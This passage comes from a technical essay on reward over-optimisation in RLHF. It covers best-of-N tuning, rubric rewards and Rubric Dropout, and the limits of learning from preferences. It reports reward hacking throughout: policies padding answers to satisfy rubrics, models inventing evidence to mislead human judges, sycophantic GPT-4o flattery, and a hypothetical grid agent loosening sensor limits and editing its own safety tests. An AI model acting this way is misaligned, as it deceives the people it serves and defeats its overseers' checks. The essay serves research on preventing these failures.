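If the reward model gives the bad output 1.5 instead of 1, soft best-of-N with 10,000 draws and the same settings now picks that output almost every time it is drawn, which amounts to 63% of the time overall. The χ² policy picks it about 17% of the time. Ordinary best-of-100 still returns it only 1% of the time, because its choice depends on which score is highest and not on the size of the gap. A small N is therefore a useful safeguard against extreme scores.

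Soft best-of-N also loses some reward when the reward model is right. With perfect scores in this example, it gets a reward of about 0.99 at β = 0.01 and 0.90 at β = 0.1, however many responses it draws.

Developers can also use a few gold labels to find the best N. Khalaf and colleagues propose this in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, the paper that proved that gold reward reverses at most once. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the setting at which the slope of the gold reward is zero. For best-of-N, differentiating the average gold reward with respect to N gives

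slope = E[gold reward · (1/N + log u)],

averaged over the chosen responses, where u is a response's proxy rank between 0 and 1. Since log u averages −1/N, the slope is the covariance between gold reward and log u. One should therefore stop when, among the winners of best-of-N, a higher proxy rank no longer goes with a higher gold reward.

The estimate of the best N doesn't have to be very precise. In the example where bad outputs score 1, using N = 30 or N = 300 instead of 100 lowers the average gold reward by only about 0.015. With 400 labelled winners at a given N, the standard error of their average gold reward is a twentieth of their standard deviation. Choosing N this way finds the peak gold reward without raising it, and if the reward model is good, the only loss is the price of the labels. The best N applies only to the prompts and reference policy that supplied the responses, so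 a developer who changes either should check it again.

### Better rubrics

A rubric replaces the single learned score with a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the met criteria's share of the total weight. This changes the reward model instead of using the same one more carefully, but it doesn't require new human comparisons.

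Zhang, Wang and colleagues designed rubrics to separate excellent responses from merely good ones because, according to their theory, errors among high scores do the most harm. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt, then compared two strong responses and added or refined criteria to capture what distinguished them. In the repeated version, it compared the two responses that scored highest under the current rubric in each round.

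They used these rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter base model with RL, with GPT-4.1-mini checking answers against the criteria. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same base model. The table gives win rates and scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria from experts.

| Training method | General prompts | Health prompts | Finance prompts | HealthBench score |
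|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a strong model's answers | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% | 0.300 |
| RL, initial rubric | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.300 |
| RL, rubric refined with one pair from a weaker model | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.291 |
| RL, one pair from a strong model | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.316 |
| RL, four pairs from several strong models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.351 |

Models trained with better rubrics reached higher quality. On general and health prompts, however, RL with the initial rubric had a lower win rate than simple imitation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also report less over-optimisation in longer runs when rubrics came from better and more varied responses.

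GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which could inflate the win rates. Using one model for both was meant to keep differences in taste between rubric writer and judge from affecting the comparison. The HealthBench scores, a partly independent check, support the same conclusion. The method's main drawback is that it needs strong responses to learn from, which may be hard to obtain for a developer whose own model is already among the best.

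### Rubric Dropout

Policies can exploit rubrics too. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific prompts, using GPT-4o mini to apply the rubrics. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini also graded the policy's answers on a separate benchmark, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that cost about 20 times as much. Claude Sonnet 4.6's grade served as the gold reward.

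The 8-billion-parameter model's gold score on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score rose to 72%. On ResearchQA, a scientific benchmark, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Late in training, every answer to a scientific prompt reached the length limit, and many of the policy's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

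Rubric Dropout removes a random share of the criteria from each rubric at every training step. It scores all 16 responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still checks every criterion in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

Suppose one response leads the others by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of ten criteria. Randomly and independently dropping each criterion half the time reduces both average leads to 5. The first lead is then either 0 or 10, with a standard deviation of 5, while the second has a standard deviation of only 1.6. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gives a much less reliable signal than broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition.

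The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model. Late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medical: peak gold | Medical: late gold | Science: peak gold | Science: late gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout raised the peak gold score slightly on science and hardly at all on medicine. It mainly slowed the decline after the peak, which remained large on science. With half the criteria dropped, the gold score fell by 16.4 points between its peak and step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The difference persisted in longer runs that made two full passes through the prompts.

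Dropout did little harm to performance on the training task. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the full-rubric reward fell by at most 0.4 points on medicine and rose slightly on science. Dropping 60% of the criteria on medicine was too much, and left the late gold score half a point below the baseline. A developer who could afford the stronger judge and stopped ordinary training at its peak would have got most of the benefit without dropout, so the method is more useful to someone who can't tell where the peak is.

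Dropping criteria independently works less well when several of them reward the same thing. If three criteria are near-copies and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, so the shared signal disappears 50% of the time. Block Dropout improved the late gold score further in both subjects and at every model size.

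POW3R takes the opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria on which the policy's responses differ most. Its late gold score on the medical benchmark was 27.0%, against 28.2% for ordinary training. Yang and colleagues suggest that this weighting concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit. They ran each condition only once, so differences of a point or two could be chance, but the large gap on science is harder to explain that way.

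## What does a reward model converge to when labels are plentiful?

As the number of comparisons, M, grows, a reward model approaches a limit that depends on how the labellers choose and which pairs they see. The convergence theorems treat each label as a noisy report of the reward that developers want, so they don't ask whether the labellers are reporting something else. If r_∞ is the limit, the error on any response has two parts:

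proxy reward − gold reward = (proxy reward − r_∞) + (r_∞ − gold reward).

The first part is estimation error, which falls with M at the rates given earlier. The second is fixed misspecification, which would remain with unlimited data. (The gold reward here is what developers actually want, not the score of a stand-in model.)

### A ceiling on the budget

If estimation errors average out to zero over repeated samples of comparisons, the squared errors add. With constants set to 1, as in the earlier budgets,

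ε² = M^(−s) + b²,

where s is the exponent of the convergence rate and b is the typical size of the fixed part. For a tolerated loss of τ, the earlier guarantee for best-of-N becomes N = τ²/ε². The table uses τ = 0.1 and a fixed error of 0.01, or 1% of the reward range.

| Comparisons, M | Exponent, s | Guaranteed N with no fixed error | Guaranteed N with b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 50 |
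| 1 million | 1 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 100 million | 1 | 1 million | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 million | 1/2 | 10 | 9 |
| 100 million | 1/2 | 100 | 50 |

With the fixed error, no amount of data guarantees more than N = 100, or 3.6 nats. A faster convergence rate doesn't change that limit, but fewer comparisons are needed to approach it. The two parts of the error are equal at 10,000 comparisons when s = 1 and at 100 million when s = 1/2. Beyond that point, unlimited data could at most halve ε², which would at most double N and add 0.7 nats.

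This is a worst-case guarantee. A fixed error does no harm if the best response still gets the highest score, but it can also do a lot of harm. In the earlier example of an answer that divides its space between accuracy and friendliness, suppose the labellers value friendliness twice as much as accuracy, while the developer wants the reverse. With more comparisons, the reward model converges on the labellers' weights instead of the developer's, and full optimisation gives a gold reward of 1 when 2 was possible.

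Most protections against estimation error don't help here. The deduction in a pessimistic score shrinks as M grows, ensemble members trained on the same labels approach the same limit, and new comparisons from the same people repeat the same choices. The χ² penalty still works because its bound covers errors from any source, but its best strength approaches a level proportional to b instead of zero.

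### Labellers who want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, and one question is whether answers should mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families.

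Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility when the answer mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 1.2 units. But the answer that mentions it wins only 20% of comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model scores it log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, below the other answer. Collecting more comparisons from the same customers makes the estimate of this gap more precise but doesn't change which answer scores higher.

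With more than two responses, the limit is less intuitive. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of uniformly random pairs, standard preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. At the minimum of the logistic loss, the slope with respect to each response's score is zero, which requires

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

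for every response a, with both sums over the other responses b. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and it increases with r(a). A response that wins more often on average must therefore get a higher score. (The paper adds a small regularisation term so that a minimum always exists.)

Suppose 60% of labellers rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but everyone prefers B to C. The average win rates are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. The reward model converges to a score for B about 0.3 points above A's, so it predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, when only 40% do. Without C in the dataset, A would have scored higher than B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) traces this behaviour to Borda voting, which can fail to choose an option that beats every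 other one head-to-head.

Whether B is the wrong choice depends on how much people care. The table gives two sets of utilities that would produce the same comparisons.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case: utility for the 60% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| First case: utility for the 40% | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| First case: average | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Second case: utility for the 60% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
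| Second case: utility for the 40% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second case: average | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

B has the highest average utility in the first case and A in the second, but no method could use the labels to tell the cases apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities. Asking people how strongly they feel would help, but it requires a different kind of label.

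Disagreement is often harmless, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, preference learning ranks responses by average utility if individual tastes act like random noise with the same distribution for every response. Disagreement causes problems when a minority has a strong interest in particular responses, as with the grant. Borda count gives little weight to extreme utilities, which the paper notes can also be an advantage, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

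Researchers disagree about how much this reduces average utility in practice. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the reduction as the ratio of the best possible average utility to the trained policy's average utility. Oko and colleagues (2026) revisit that measure in a paper subtitled "RLHF is a decent utilitarian aligner".

Hidden context can also come from the instructions that labellers receive. In Anthropic's preference data, some labellers chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, and a reward model trained on the combined data isn't given the instruction behind each label. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts. The rate was 52.4% with the helpfulness data, 3.7% with the harmlessness data and 25.1% with both.

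One remedy is a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response, which is wide when labellers judge the response by conflicting standards. Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of this distribution instead of the mean lowered the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% in one version, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. In another version, it lowered the rate from 30.5% to 20.3% but reduced accuracy by two points. These tests scored fixed pairs of responses, so they don't show how a policy trained on the 1st-percentile scores would behave.

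### Labellers who can be misled

People who agree about what they want can still misjudge which response provides it. If 60% of hurried labellers choose a persuasive wrong answer over a plain correct one, the reward model converges to scoring the wrong answer log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, higher. Increasing the number of labels from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of this gap from 0.2 to 0.02, but the wrong answer still scores higher. Under the exponential tilt at β = 0.1, the gap multiplies the reference policy's odds of giving the wrong answer rather than the correct one by 58.

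In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether optimisation makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Then 35 experienced readers, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. For the programs, 10 programming students, who could run the code, had ten minutes each.

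The reading task used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. The programming task rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. The table gives results before and after RLHF, where a false positive is a wrong output that the evaluator accepted.

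| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, the readers did worse than chance. The trained models invented evidence or quoted it selectively, and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed harder ones. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

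The reading results now look like weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens before giving it to the policy. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages contained too little information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right.

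Chandna and colleagues reran the setting that used the general reward model, with a newer language model that could read whole passages and reason before answering. When the policy and the reward model both saw the full passage, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but again withheld the passage from the reward model and cut it short for the policy, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the proxy reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings. They found that the code also cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task.

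*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers, who argue that many developers shorten inputs to save computation, and that withholding the passage imitates human judges who have no time to check a long document. The second point has some merit, but a judge who can check part of a passage is much better placed than one who can check none of it. The human error rates do measure how convincing these policies became, but they show the effect of a very large fixed error, since no number of comparisons could have taught those reward models which answers were correct. It is still unclear how often standard RLHF misleads people.

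### Feedback that measures the wrong thing

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval has misled people in practice, and distinguish between ordinary users' feedback and paid annotators' judgements. The sycophantic GPT-4o update described earlier is a well-documented case involving user feedback. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

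The reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

Before release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Their reactions to the updated policy's own responses were the kind of data that should correct a reward model trained on too few comparisons or on comparisons of the wrong responses. But these reactions favoured the sycophantic model, because the test relied on the same sort of approval as the training signal. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy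 and went ahead because the user data was positive.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A rating given seconds after an answer can't reflect whether the advice turned out well a month later.

GPT-4o's sycophancy may be an extreme example of a common tendency. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites several studies in which some kinds of sycophancy grew stronger after RLHF, possibly because the preference data favoured agreeable answers. It also notes that benchmarks show where sycophancy occurs but not what causes it.

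### Why gold-model experiments leave this out

When a gold model replaces people, it both labels the comparisons and grades the final policy. If it overrates confident nonsense, the proxy learns the same error and the optimised policy exploits it. The gold model then scores the result highly, so the experiment records an improvement. Using a single gold model also leaves out groups with conflicting interests, and the model gives a response the same score when labelling as when grading, however long a human would need to find the mistake.

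Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their 2022 study. They say their design doesn't capture a second source of over-optimisation, a mismatch between the labels and what people intend. Their example is a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

Adding random label noise to such an experiment does not simulate a bias that labellers share. When Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, the response that the gold model preferred still won most of its comparisons, so enough data would recover the right order. A shared bias can make the worse response win most of the time. Curves that relate gold reward to M therefore show how quickly a proxy approaches the source of its labels, but not how far that source is from what people want.

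### Is a fixed objective bound to fail?

If some misspecification always remains, a sufficiently strong optimiser might always exploit it. Marklund and colleagues formalise this worry in a theorem about objectives that score outcomes rather than actions. They define a catastrophe as any result below a chosen threshold between two baselines. The first is a policy chosen with no knowledge of the world or of anyone's goals, which is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. The second is a highly capable agent pursuing an arbitrary objective, which is much worse because it may rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

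To stay above that threshold, a proxy has to identify more than one good outcome, because the agent may be unable to reach any particular one. If a capable agent can reach any given outcome with probability p, the proxy has to identify about 1/p good outcomes before the agent is likely to be able to reach one of them. In the earlier example, p was one in a million, which is why the theorem's minimum was as high as 2.3 million bits.

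In one of the paper's examples, a utility company uses a coding agent to maintain an energy grid's software, and rewards it for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensor limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The company could prohibit both tricks once it knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible tricks to list in advance.

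The theorem assumes that the agent fully maximises the proxy, and that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. It also assumes that whether an outcome is reachable is unrelated to how good it is, and that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. The last assumption is the easiest to dispute, because a reward model trained to penalise some blackouts can also penalise blackouts that were not in its training data.

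Marklund and colleagues reply that grouping similar outcomes changes little, provided that outcomes in the same group are either all reachable or all unreachable. Suppose instead that a group contains a million similar outcomes, each independently reachable with a probability of one in a million. The agent can then reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four. The theorem gives only a lower limit, and four bits would hardly be enough in practice. But the 2.3 million figure depends on an assumption about reachability that nobody has tested for real tasks.

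The assumption of full maximisation also matters. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any limit on how much information a proxy can carry, however small, some proxy within that limit improves on the harmless baseline if optimisation is weak enough. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. This result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", is consistent with the early rise in gold reward found in experiments, but it doesn't identify the right amount of optimisation. They also note that developers usually stop training early and then freeze the model, so a deployed system isn't explicitly maximising anything. They leave open whether it might behave as if it were.

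Perhaps the best reply is that an agent need not treat its reward as final. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. In a new situation, the agent considers the true rewards that could have led to the same stated one, and avoids actions that would be bad under some of them. The paper's experiments suggest that this can reduce side effects and reward hacking. Marklund and colleagues likewise recommend that agents, while working, keep learning what people want. But human feedback reduces misspecification only where people can recognise a bad result, and the users who tested the GPT-4o update mostly liked it.
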